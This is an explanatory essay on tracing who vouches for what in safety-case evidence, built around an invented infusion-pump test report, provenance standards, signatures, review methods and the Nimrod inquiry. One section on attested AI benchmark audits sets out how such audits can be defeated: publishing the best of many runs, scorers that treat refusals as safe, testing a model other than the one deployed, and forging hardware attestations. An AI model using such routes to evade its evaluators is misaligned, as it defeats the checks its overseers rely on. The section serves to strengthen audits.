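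The note has limits of its own. Nobody can list everything they didn't see, so the entry should cover only things that could make the assertion false. Deciding which things those are takes judgement, and Moss might not think of the log. She might also write "nothing" out of carelessness. Even then, the reviewer would have a false statement with a name on it, which is easier to follow up than a silence. (A company that doesn't want to publish its employees' names could use staff numbers, provided that each person keeps the same number throughout the safety case.)

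### Clutter, and the price of a second layer

One objection is that the diagram will be unreadable. Hawkins and colleagues found that single arguments were already becoming "voluminous, rambling". Reviewers struggled with their size, and authors sometimes left out necessary parts without noticing. A diagram with 50 test reports and a four-line note beside each circle would be worse.

Their answer also works for the notes, which can go in the confidence layer behind a claim point, so the main diagram gains only a black rectangle for each item. Hawkins and colleagues say that in their early experience the separation made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They were assessing their own method, and a smaller core argument doesn't mean less material overall. Bloomfield and Rushby, for similar reasons, keep their arguments small by putting the details of theories, models and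 evidence assembly outside the argument.

The second layer takes a lot of work. The full pattern for a single evidence item has nine claims before the author cites anything in support: the top claim, one each for trustworthiness and appropriateness, and three under each of those. For 50 test reports, that comes to 450 claims. The insulin-pump example has ten claim points in its first two levels, before it reaches any evidence. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may be impractical to argue for confidence in every assertion of a large safety case, and suggest giving priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. A reviewer then has to check the choice of what to leave out or take it on trust.

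The layer also has to be updated when the safety argument changes. If the manufacturer repeats the tests on build 3.3 and replaces TR-017 with a new report, someone has to remember to revise the material behind ACP1. The black rectangle looks the same whether the argument behind it is current, out of date or empty.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to understand the overall argument and to make "deep dives" into a few areas, since it isn't their job to examine every detail. That is realistic, but an awkward fact in the confidence layer could then be on file for years without anyone outside the company reading it.

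The four-entry note takes less work than a full confidence argument because it is much shorter. Notes for 50 report authors would take 200 short entries, plus more wherever one person relied on another. The manufacturer could then use the nine-claim pattern only for items where something in the "not seen" entry could change the decision to approve the pump. The notes can stay in the second layer, but the speaker's name should go on the main diagram, in the evidence assertion. "A. Moss states that" adds only four words to the rectangle, and a reviewer who never opens the second layer will still know whom to ask about the number of runs.

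## What can provenance records and digital signatures settle?

A reviewer could search the notes in a small safety case by hand for everything that "P. Hale" vouched for, but a large project needs a database. For example, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, in *Safety Evidence Traceability*, examined a railway hazard log with over 500 entries and over 2,500 links from safety requirements to other kinds of document.

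The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines what kinds of thing a model of an assurance case can contain and how they can connect. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the latest formal version listed in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026.

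### The pump report as a database record

SACM keeps the argument and the evidence in separate packages. In the evidence package, an Artifact is an item such as a report or a plan, and a Resource is the actual file or paper copy. An Activity is a piece of work with a start and an end time, and a Technique is the method behind it. An Event is a dated change to an Artifact, such as its creation or withdrawal. A Participant is any party involved, which can be a person, an organisation or a tool, so the test rig gets its own entry.

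Here is the infusion-pump report as such a record, with invented dates:

| SACM element | Entry | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Test report TR-017 | A. Moss (author), the tester's run sheets, Hale's summary |
| Artifact | Hale's summary of the 12 runs | P. Hale (author), the rig's log |
| Artifact | The rig's log | The alarm tests |
| Resource | A PDF on the laboratory's server | TR-017 |
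| Activity | Alarm tests, 4 to 7 March | The tester, the rig, procedure AP-4 |
| Technique | Procedure AP-4 | The alarm tests |
| Participant | A. Moss, P. Hale, the tester, the approver, the rig | The items they produced or handled |
| Event | Approval of TR-017, 12 March | TR-017, the approver |

An Artifact can also have Properties, which may be objective facts or somebody's judgement. If the rig's log had the Property "412 runs" and TR-017 had "400 runs", a program could flag the difference before anyone opened either document.

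In the argument package, a reference to TR-017 connects to the claim it supports. OMG notes that this connection is "itself an assertion on behalf of the user". This assertion is the safety-case author's link in the testimony chain, although the connection has no field of its own for the author's name. SACM also lets an author mark a connection as counter-evidence, which would suit the 12 silent runs.

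*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains two features that would help with the four-entry note on speaker, assertion, basis and what the speaker did not see. Someone writing a safety case can attach any named value to an element, so the entry for TR-017 could include "not seen: the rig's log". They can also attach a claim about another claim, or about the connection between a claim and its evidence, so the confidence argument can go in the same database.

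### Finding everything that depends on one person

To find what depends on Hale, a query would work outwards from his entry:

1. Collect every Artifact linked to Hale as author or signatory. This gives his summary of the 12 runs and the maintenance record for the rig.
2. Collect every Artifact that relies on one of those. This adds TR-017, which used his summary.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new turns up.
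4. List every claim that cites any of these Artifacts.

The list contains the claims that the alarm sounds in time and that the rig was in working order. If the safety case presents these as independent, the reviewer now knows that they aren't. She could also trace two test reports back to the people behind them and look for names common to both.

The query can only follow links that someone has entered. Suppose Hale's work reaches a claim through five links, and the project's staff record each link correctly 95% of the time. The query would find the whole path only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). It would also miss items entered under "Peter Hale" or under the name of his department. When it finds no connection between two reports, the reports may be independent, or someone may have forgotten to enter a link.

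SACM's relationship between evidence elements is generic, and users explain what it means in a name and a description. One engineer may write "author" where another writes "prepared by", so a project needs its own fixed list of terms before a query like this works reliably. Users can also leave out an Artifact's version and date.

Wei and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, also left open how a record should refer to material outside it, such as one branch of a fault tree. They show one way to do it, but OMG had not standardised any. (Robert Martin's comments on OMG's text for version 2.3 propose a standard field for such references.)

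Besides searching the record, software can help re-evaluate a safety case when engineering documents change. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a method for doing this automatically, which includes a prototype called ACME for managing SACM safety cases. Its case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle whose evidence includes formal verification of its safety controller. A program can recheck a mathematical proof about a controller, but not whether Hale's cable was loose on the day.

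### Does SACM fit what industry needs?

Few tests of SACM have been published, and the most detailed concern early versions. In *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM*, De la Vara reviewed 28 publications that had analysed or implemented version 1.0 or its predecessors, or discussed their possible use. Fifteen only mentioned a possible connection with their own results, or suggested that someone should study it. He found one realistic and fairly detailed example of SACM in use. Most of SACM's classes had never appeared in any example, so he thought a critic could argue that nobody had shown a need for them.

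Two of the publications on evidence management found SACM's notion of evidence unclear, and one also suggested that some classes might be redundant or overlap. De la Vara had co-written both, so this isn't independent confirmation. He also noted that people involved in or connected with a single European project had contributed to 12 of the 22 publications on safety, which made it hard to judge interest elsewhere.

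In *An analysis of safety evidence management with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2017), De la Vara, Génova and colleagues compared SACM 1.1 with requirements from industry and earlier research. They called the standard promising but identified several improvements and extensions it needed. OMG changed SACM substantially in version 2.0 the following year, so some of these criticisms may no longer apply, but the changes don't show that companies find the new version usable.

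Nair and colleagues designed their own, smaller model of evidence and looked for its parts in the files of three real projects, one automotive and two railway. The model separates an artefact from its use as evidence for a particular claim, since one document can support one claim and cast doubt on another. It also records who created, changed, evaluated, approved or withdrew each item. They found every class and relationship in the model somewhere in the files, sometimes only implicitly, so the information needed for a provenance record probably exists in many projects already.

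More worryingly for a reviewer, the researchers found no evidence that challenged or refuted a claim in any of the three projects, although the model has a place for both. They also found no withdrawn evidence. They suggest that this was because they had mostly seen the final documents, prepared to show that the systems were safe. Somebody similarly removed the 12 awkward runs from the pump report before it was final. A provenance record that a company assembles from final documents would therefore be neat but would omit those runs too.

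### The same record in W3C PROV

SACM is specific to assurance cases. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can describe the origin of anything from a newspaper chart to a medical dataset. It has three main types: an entity is a thing, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. Most of the pump record translates directly:

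- TR-017 (entity) *was generated by* the writing of the report (activity).
- The writing of the report *used* Hale's summary (entity).
- TR-017 *was attributed to* A. Moss (agent).
- The alarm tests (activity) *were associated with* the tester (agent).
- The tester *acted on behalf of* the laboratory (agent).

The last line records what PROV calls delegation, which means the laboratory keeps some responsibility for work the tester did in its name. This is useful to record in case the tester later leaves. PROV also lets users group such statements into a bundle and describe the bundle's origin, so a reader can find out who wrote the provenance record.

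PROV has no terms for claims or arguments, so it can't show that TR-017 supports the alarm claim. Attribution is also weaker than testimony, because it links the report to Moss without showing which sentences she could vouch for from her own knowledge.

Some recent research on safety cases uses "provenance" differently, to mean who or what wrote the argument. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained neural networks to tell assurance cases written by people from those generated by the language model GPT-4o. They report an F1 score of about 0.94, where 1 would mean no mistakes. Their collection had only 46 human-written cases and 217 generated ones. They had also used GPT-4o to supply the links between the parts of the generated cases, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise those links.

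"Provenance" can mean who wrote a safety case or where its evidence came from, and knowing the first doesn't settle the second. An engineer might write every word of an argument that rests on TR-017, and a reviewer who knew that a person wrote it still wouldn't know who discarded the 12 runs. A language model might also write a clear argument that cites sound tests by a careful laboratory.

### What a signature proves

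Anyone with access to a provenance database can usually edit it. Digital signatures deal with this problem, using two pieces of mathematics.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string under a modern hash function. The signer of a file produces a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

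The open-source project in-toto applies these tools to software. Its signed statements, called attestations, come in several types, including one for test results. For the pump it would work like this:

1. The laboratory's computer calculates the hash of the software file for build 3.2.
2. It writes a statement whose subject is the file's name and hash. The statement gives an overall result (passed, warned or failed) and the configuration of the tests. It can also list by name the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed.
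3. It signs the statement with the laboratory's private key.
4. The reviewer checks the signature with the laboratory's public key, which she must have obtained from a source she trusts.
5. She calculates the hash of the software in the pump on sale and compares it with the one in the statement.
6. She decides whether this signer, these tests and this result are good enough for her purpose.

If the signature is valid, someone with access to this private key signed this exact content, and nobody has changed the content since. (This assumes that the signing method is sound. If a thief has copied the key, the "someone" may be the thief.)

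A digital signature would reveal any edit made to the statement after signing, and step 5 would show that the pump on sale ran build 3.3. Readers would no longer have to trust the safety-case author about the version number.

A valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true or complete. The laboratory could sign "400 tests passed" without running any tests. Suppose the tester typed "3.2" and the computer then hashed the file named 3.2 in the laboratory's archive, while the pump on the bench was running 3.1. The hash and signature would be correct, but they would tie the results to software that nobody had tested. The in-toto statement could also list 400 passed tests and no failures, because Hale had set aside the 12 runs before the computer signed anything. The signature would make later changes to the report detectable, but it wouldn't reveal the missing runs.

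Signing earlier would make missing runs easier to detect. The rig could sign the record of each run as it ended, include in each record the hash of the one before, and send every hash straight to the regulator. If someone later removed run 137, the record of run 138 would contain a hash that matched no record in the log. The laboratory could rebuild and re-sign its whole log, but the new hashes wouldn't match those the regulator already had. Hale would then have to argue openly that the 12 runs didn't count. The regulator would still not know about a run made with the logging switched off.

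The value of a signature as evidence also depends on whose key made it. If a server signs reports automatically, the signature is evidence about the server and doesn't show whether Moss read the report. A signature from Moss's personal key shows that she approved the text or that someone else used her key, but not what she checked before signing.

### AI benchmarks that run inside secure hardware

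In the examples so far, the computer that signs the result belongs to people with an interest in it. This problem is especially serious for AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. A developer that publishes a model's score usually ran the test itself. An outside auditor could run it instead, but the developer may not want to hand over the model, and the auditor may not want to hand over the questions because the developer could train the model on them.

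In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the benchmark inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including software the owner controls. They built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public.

The general procedure is similar to the one for a signed test result, except that the hardware does the signing. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions, both encrypted. The hardware hashes the program it loads, and that program hashes the model and the questions before it runs the test. The hardware then signs the program's hash and output, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider. A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes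 with the ones she expected.

This removes several links from the chain, because nobody has to vouch for having run the stated program on the stated model or for having copied the score correctly. Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. In the pump laboratory, the equivalent would be a sealed rig that read the software out of the pump, ran the tests and signed the result without letting the staff touch anything.

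Provenance records and signatures can't settle whether the benchmark was a good choice. If it has no questions about a particular danger, the score carries no information about that danger, however well the hardware protects the score from tampering. Someone also needs to read the program and confirm that it scores the answers properly, since its hash would be just as valid if it counted every refusal to answer as safe.

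The hash identifies the model that took the test, but a customer may be using a retrained version, or the same model with different instructions and filters. *Attestable Audits* addresses part of this problem by letting users verify that they are interacting with the audited model, but this works only if the developer also runs the public service inside secure hardware.

The developer can also choose which result to publish. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time, at random, and the benchmark has 200 questions. A single run has about a 6% chance of producing two or fewer dangerous answers, a measured rate of 1% or less. A developer who runs the benchmark 20 times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one such run, and can publish it with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the auditor would have to control how often the program runs, or the hardware would have to report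 every run to an outside party.

A reader also has to trust the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with physical access to a server extracts the secret keys used to sign these attestations and can then forge new ones. An AI developer that runs the benchmark in its own data centre has that access, so the reader still needs somebody's word about who could reach the server.

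## What should a reviewer ask about each evidence item, and how can the answers be checked?

A reviewer without a signed log or secure hardware to rely on must question people and then check whether their answers are true. Published guidance offers a good deal of help with the argument in a safety case, but less with the people behind the evidence.

### Kelly's step-by-step review

In 2007 Tim Kelly of the University of York published a method for reviewing safety arguments, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) reprints. The reviewer takes four steps in order:

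1. Find the argument. If the safety case is ordinary prose, she can mark claims, assumptions and evidence with coloured highlighters, then try to redraw the whole thing in GSN.
2. Check its form. She looks for circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence with no clear purpose.
3. Check that the author has explained enough for her to follow each step.
4. Criticise it. She asks whether the support is strong enough for the conclusion.

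Kelly advises a reviewer who can't complete a step to stop, since an argument may look weak in step 4 only because the author explained it badly. Reviewers often get stuck at the beginning, where they have to do "industrial archaeology" to dig the argument out of the documents. Their first rounds of comments are then more about presentation than substance.

Several of Kelly's criteria for step 4 apply to testimony. Two items aren't independent if they start from the same flawed model of the system. A test of an earlier software version may not be relevant to the current one. Evidence about how people worked, such as the laboratory's accreditation, supports a claim about the product only indirectly.

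SCSC adds a fifth step, in which the reviewer audits the evidence. She checks that each item exists and supports the claim above it. For example, if the claim is that engineers have closed every entry in the hazard log, she checks the entries in the log. She also considers how many mistakes she has found in the item, whether competent people reviewed it, how experienced its authors were and whether the tools were fit for the job.

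The pump report would do well in this audit because TR-017 exists, reports 400 passes, may contain no typing errors, and has been signed by an approver. SCSC does warn that a good safety case can't be selective, and tells the reviewer to consider whether facts outside it might challenge the argument. But its main advice for finding such facts is to have extensive knowledge of the field. That knowledge would help her think of ways an alarm can fail, but she could have it and still not know that this laboratory had set aside 12 runs in March.

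### What experts look for in an item

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, start with a single item and ask whether this type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular example can, and whether anyone can trust it to deliver what it appears to offer.

For the pump, tests are a suitable type of evidence, although they can't prove that the alarm never fails. The second question covers matters such as the software version and whether the tests included enough situations. For the third, Hawkins and Kelly look at the work that produced the item and consider how each element of it could have gone wrong. They borrow from HAZOP, a method in which engineers look for possible failures by applying words like "less" or "other than" to each part of a process. Applied to the people who ran a software test, "less" could mean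 that they weren't competent enough, and "as well as" could mean that the developers also did the testing. Applied to the test cases, "other than" could mean that someone specified the wrong expected output.

Their example applies these words only to the people, tools, process description and test cases that go into the testing. Used this way, the words would lead a reviewer to the 12 runs only if the laboratory's procedure forbade setting runs aside. A reviewer can easily apply them to the results too. "Less" would then suggest that somebody passed on fewer results than the laboratory obtained.

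Nair and colleagues interviewed experts to find out what they rely on when assessing evidence. The experts' approaches differed substantially. The researchers drew up a set of factors from the answers and compared it with 16 checklists from aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. The checklists added three factors, two of which concern the format and structure of the document.

Nair and colleagues arranged the factors in a tree and built a prototype program, EviCA, around it. The branch for trustworthiness covers people, methods, tools, the document's contents and past use of the evidence. The questions about people cover their competence, independence, experience in the field and earlier work of the same kind. The assessor answers each question on a five-point scale and states how sure she is of the answer. EviCA combines the answers, calculates the remaining doubt and draws a confidence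 argument for the item.

Nair and colleagues' worked example shows how a summary can lose what the answers contained. For a hazard log, four answers combine to give 9.9% support for "medium" confidence, 45.2% for "high" and 28.1% for "very high", with 16.8% left as doubt. They report this as medium confidence in the log and very low confidence in the assessment. They appear to have mistakenly taken the median of the five percentages (two of which are zero) instead of the median grade, which is "high". Under their own definition, the assessor's confidence in the assessment is the total of the percentages, about 83%, which is "very high" on their scale. Anyone who read only the two labels would not know that the answers were fairly favourable.

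To evaluate EviCA, the researchers emailed a short presentation, a demonstration video and a questionnaire to practitioners they knew. They also asked them to tell colleagues and posted the material on LinkedIn. Nine people replied, all with more than two years' experience in safety certification or assessment. Eight agreed that being able to express doubt was useful, and seven said they would use the approach if their organisation offered it. Six thought the range of factors was adequate. Six also expected more accurate assessments, although the percentages in the chart for that question add up to 111, so at least one is wrong.

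This is an encouraging first reaction, but the participants watched a video and didn't assess any evidence with the tool. Many may also have known the researchers. The study therefore can't show whether EviCA would improve anyone's decisions. Assessors can add their own factors to the tree, and would need to for the pump, because none of the built-in factors covers what a speaker personally saw or what somebody left out.

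### Seven questions for one item

The existing lists mostly deal with documents, tools and qualifications. To reach what particular people know, a reviewer can put seven questions to anyone in the chain. They combine the four-entry note with Walton's critical questions about bias and other witnesses, and they give omissions a question of their own. If A. Moss, the pump report's author, answers frankly, the result might be:

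| Question | Moss's answer about TR-017 |
|---|---|
| What exactly do you assert? | All 400 overdose-alarm tests passed on build 3.2 |
| Who asserts it? | I do, as the report's author |
| What did you see yourself? | The tester's run sheets and P. Hale's summary, but not the runs or the rig's log |
| What did you take from others? | The build number and results from the tester, and the cause of some silent runs from Hale |
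| What was left out, and who decided that? | 12 runs with no recorded alarm. Hale blamed the rig, and I decided not to mention them |
| What do you stand to gain? | The manufacturer pays the laboratory and may give us its next pump |
| Who else could say otherwise? | The tester, and the technician who looked at the cable |

Moss might not be so helpful. If she believes that a run with a broken microphone never counted as a test, she can honestly answer "nothing" to the fifth question. But she names Hale in her answer to the fourth, so the reviewer can ask him the same questions. The seventh question leads the reviewer to the tester, who made all 412 runs. The reviewer has several chances to learn about the missing runs, and each depends on a different person's idea of what is worth mentioning.

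It's better to ask Moss how many times the laboratory ran the pump and what happened to each run than to ask "Did you leave anything out?", which she can answer with a quick "no". She then has to give a number, admit that she doesn't know it, or say something that could conflict with the log.

People may take the sixth question as an accusation. The reviewer can get most of the same information by asking who paid for the work, when they needed the result and what the consequences of a failure would have been.

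If the answer to the last question is "nobody", the item depends entirely on one person's word. It may still be true, but the reviewer has good reason to examine it before an item that several people could contradict.

### An answer on file is still only an answer

Once Moss has said that there were 412 runs, the reviewer knows what to look for, but not yet whether the number is right. All seven boxes on the form could be filled in without anybody having checked a fact, and someone who reads the form a year later may take it as proof of a thorough review.

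A reviewer can add two columns beside each answer, one for what it was compared with and one for who made the comparison. She can't check everything, so she should be free to write "not checked", which is more useful to the next reader than a tick for a check nobody made.

A reviewer checks an answer by comparing it with something the speaker couldn't have influenced. If Moss says in a meeting that Hale found a loose cable and then confirms it by email, the reviewer has two records of one statement. She could learn more from the technician's repair sheet if he wrote it before anyone asked about the 12 runs.

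### How auditors rank their sources

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the company whose accounts they examine supplies much of the evidence and usually wants a favourable result. Two international standards deal with this. ISA 500 covers audit evidence in general, and ISA 505 covers external confirmations, which are replies that a third party, such as the company's bank, sends directly to the auditor.

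aCOWtancy's *The relevance and reliability of audit evidence*, a set of training notes, summarises the ranking in ISA 500. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent outside source, if the auditor obtains it directly, if it is written down and if it is an original. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, an audit manual, gives much the same ranking but adds that reliability depends on the circumstances in which the auditor obtains the evidence.

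The pump rig's log can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the reviewer gets it. A spreadsheet that the manufacturer exports and emails to her is an internal copy. If she goes to the laboratory and downloads the file from the rig, she has an original that she obtained directly, although the laboratory controlled the rig until she arrived.

According to the auditors' manual, good evidence about one assertion also can't make up for having none about another. For example, proof that a company's stock exists doesn't show what it is worth. Similarly, for the pump, excellent evidence that 400 runs passed doesn't help to show that there were only 400.

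A laboratory paid by the manufacturer resembles what auditors call a management's expert. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500, Audit Evidence*, the British version of the standard, has separate guidance on the competence, capabilities and objectivity of such experts, and on understanding and evaluating their work. It also has separate guidance on information that the company produces itself.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is revising both. Its draft of the new ISA 500, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives target dates of the last quarter of 2027 for the final ISA 500 and the first quarter of 2028 for ISA 505.

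### Six ways to check an answer

A safety reviewer can do some things that an auditor can't, such as repeating a test. Her options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are to do the work again, watch someone do it, sample the raw records, ask an outside party, interview people separately, or accept a signed declaration.

Repeating the tests gives her first-hand evidence about the alarm, if she makes enough runs. If all 12 silent runs were real failures, the alarm fails about 2.9% of the time. Fifty new runs would then have a 23% chance of showing no failures, and 100 runs about a 5% chance. She should use a different rig, since the old one would repeat any mistake in its rule for what counts as a pass. Likewise, to check an analysis such as a fault tree, she should have someone else build the tree from the original drawings and failure records, without the first analyst's list of assumptions.

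Watching tests takes less work than repeating a whole test campaign. An observer can read the version number on the pump's screen and hear whether the alarm sounds. But she sees only the sessions she attends, and people may follow the procedure more carefully when she is there. She also has to arrange her visits in advance, so it is too late to observe the March tests.

The reviewer can check the raw records if the laboratory has kept them. Here the direction of the search matters more than the size of the sample. If she picks 20 of the 400 tests in the report and looks for each in the rig's log, she will find them all. Checking all 400 would give the same result, because the 12 discarded runs aren't in the report. If she instead picks 20 of the 412 entries in the log and looks for them in the report, she has about a 45% chance of hitting at least one discarded run. With 50 entries the chance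 is about 79%. In this case she could also count the log entries, which takes a minute and is certain to reveal the difference.

An outside party can often confirm a particular fact. If a calibration company serviced the rig the week after the tests, the reviewer could write to it and ask what condition the microphone cable was in. She should send the letter herself and have the reply come straight to her, because otherwise someone at the manufacturer could choose whom to ask or forward only the convenient part of the answer. The calibration company may also want to keep the manufacturer as a customer, and may know only about the day of its visit.

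The auditors rank interviews as weaker evidence, but interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The tester may remember that someone switched the logging off for a morning, in which case any runs from that morning would be missing from the log. The reviewer should ask the tester, Hale and Moss separately how many runs there were, because in a group the two junior people may agree with whoever speaks first. Matching answers are still weak support if all three have just read the same report. A disagreement is more useful because it gives the reviewer a specific point to check in the records.

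A signed declaration is the easiest check and adds the least, since the same person repeats the same statement. It helps most when it is specific. Moss could sign "TR-017 is accurate" without thinking about it, but she might hesitate to sign "the laboratory made no runs other than the 400 in this report".

The order depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Repeating the tests is the best way to find out whether the alarm works, but it doesn't show whether Moss's report was complete. Reading the original log is a stronger check of completeness and takes much less work. She may want to do both, because if the laboratory left awkward results out of this report, it may also have left them out of reports of tests she can't repeat.

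### Where to start when time is short

Suppose the pump's safety case cites 50 items and the reviewer has time to trace ten. She can start from the decision and set aside any item that couldn't change it. Kelly's idea of robustness helps her choose, because a result that beats its target by a wide margin can absorb more error than one that only just meets it.

Perhaps 20 items remain, and next she looks for sources that several of them share. If eight reports come from the same test rig, an hour with the engineer who wrote its pass rule helps her check all eight. If five depend on Hale's judgement, she should talk to Hale early. A provenance database would help her find these groups. Without one, she can look for names, tools and laboratories that recur in the reports.

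She should save two or three of her ten places for items picked at random from the 30 she passed over. Otherwise a manufacturer that learns how she chooses will know which items she won't check. The random picks also help her check whether she was right to pass over the others. If five of the 30 had a serious hidden fault, three random picks would have about a 43% chance of including at least one.

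Novelty is another reason to check an item more closely. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, discusses the McDermid Square, a British Ministry of Defence chart on which the argument and evidence need to be more extensive and more independent as the problem and the solution become less familiar. A reviewer could reasonably spend less time on an alarm that hospitals have used for years than on one with a new way of detecting an overdose.

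### Would any of this improve decisions?

Engineers who have filled in many checklists may expect that, after a few projects, someone will fill in this one by copying the answers from an earlier project.

Some questions are harder to answer by rote than others. The hazard-log example by Nair and colleagues includes the checklist question "Is there information on the competency of the personnel?" An engineer could truthfully answer "yes" even if the information showed that the staff did poor work. "How many runs were there?" is harder to answer by rote because it needs a number, and last year's number will be wrong. A tired engineer can still copy the number from the report's first page without checking it.

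The more serious objection is that hardly anyone has measured whether such reviews lead to better decisions. The same is true of safety cases as a whole, and Habli and colleagues, who work in the field at York, call the empirical evidence for their value weak. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on earlier publications and interviews with practitioners. The York group describes accounts of big projects that used safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Critics such as Nancy Leveson have suggested that safety cases might do harm even apart from their cost, and Habli and colleagues take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, in which authors look mainly for evidence that their system is safe. Other critics would rather spend the money on detailed standards for each industry.

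Habli and colleagues also give what seems to be the best reply, which is that weak evidence for a method isn't evidence that it fails. Nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either, because their effects are very hard to measure. So it is more useful to ask whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives.

Without the seven questions, an experienced reviewer would probably read the report and use her own judgement. Experts differ so much in what they look for that some would ask about discarded runs and some wouldn't. A list should lead more reviewers to ask about them. It could also lead reviewers to stop once they had asked all seven questions, and miss something that an inquisitive person without a list would have found.

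Habli and colleagues want anyone who proposes a method to explain how it should work, so that researchers can test each stage. For the question about omissions, the stages might be that Moss discloses the 12 runs, the reviewer follows them up, and her findings change the decision. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same set of reports, some with runs missing, and give only one group the list. They could then count the omissions each group found, the false alarms and the hours spent. This would be far faster than waiting years for accident figures. Habli and colleagues would also want observations from real projects, because context greatly affects how people use a safety method.

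As an example of a possible research finding, they suggest that a method might work "only when safety case developers perceived that a regulator was going to rigorously review" the case. The seven questions may well depend on the same condition. If a laboratory has answered them on five projects and nobody has ever asked to see the rig's log, it has little reason to write more than "nothing" in the fifth box.

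## What did inquiries find where nobody had examined the chain?

A public inquiry asks witnesses much the same questions a careful reviewer would, but usually after people have died. It can spend years on the questions, and some inquiries can compel witnesses to answer. Two British inquiries traced the evidence closely enough to show who vouched for what and whether anyone had checked.

A link in a testimony chain can fail in three ways. The speaker may state something she knows to be false, leave out something that matters, or sign for work she hasn't looked at. These can overlap, since a deliberate omission can be as dishonest as a false statement.

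### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and the British government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reprints Haddon-Cave's executive summary, says that a hot-air duct set fire to fuel that had collected beside it. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct. He inferred the source of the fuel, because most of the wreckage disappeared, and thought it had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling. A coroner reached a different view of the fuel's source.

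From September 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case. Work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems was in an awkward position because companies that later became part of it had designed the duct and the refuelling equipment.

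BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73. When it handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since H73 was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the customer's project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly. The chain failed at this link because, he found, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

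The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. It signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

QinetiQ's signature is a clear example of signing without checking. If nobody at QinetiQ had read the reports, its signature was about as likely to appear on a bad safety case as on a good one, so it added no evidence that the case was good. Someone who saw the signatures of a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser could easily have counted three opinions when there was only one.

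It isn't clear what QinetiQ's signature was supposed to mean. Haddon-Cave says that the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and that QinetiQ never clarified its own role. The project team and QinetiQ could each have assumed that the other was checking the case.

Someone at the handover meeting could probably have exposed the unfinished work by asking how many hazards there were and how many were still open, then checking the answer against the entries. SCSC recommends this check for a hazard log in its audit step. Asking QinetiQ's representative which reports he or she had read would have revealed QinetiQ's part.

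However, exposing the gap might not have saved the aircraft. The project team later dealt with the hazards that BAE Systems had left unfinished, but it classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. So the team at some point knew that work remained and did it badly. Haddon-Cave concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss, but such a case requires much more than an honest count of open hazards.

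A reviewer who doubted the word "Tolerable" could have checked it against the aircraft's service history, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the hazard log. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".

The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, which gave people a reason not to look. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into paperwork. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that authors stop after each level of an argument to look for ways it could be wrong, and that independent reviewers examine the result. Stopping to look for errors might well have countered this complacency. The Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser, so independent review would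 have helped less unless the reviewers had to state what they had read.

Haddon-Cave's proposals include bringing safety cases in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". Doing the work in-house would remove the handover at which BAE Systems misled its customer, but the ministry's own team made the mistake about H73.

### One fire test before Grenfell

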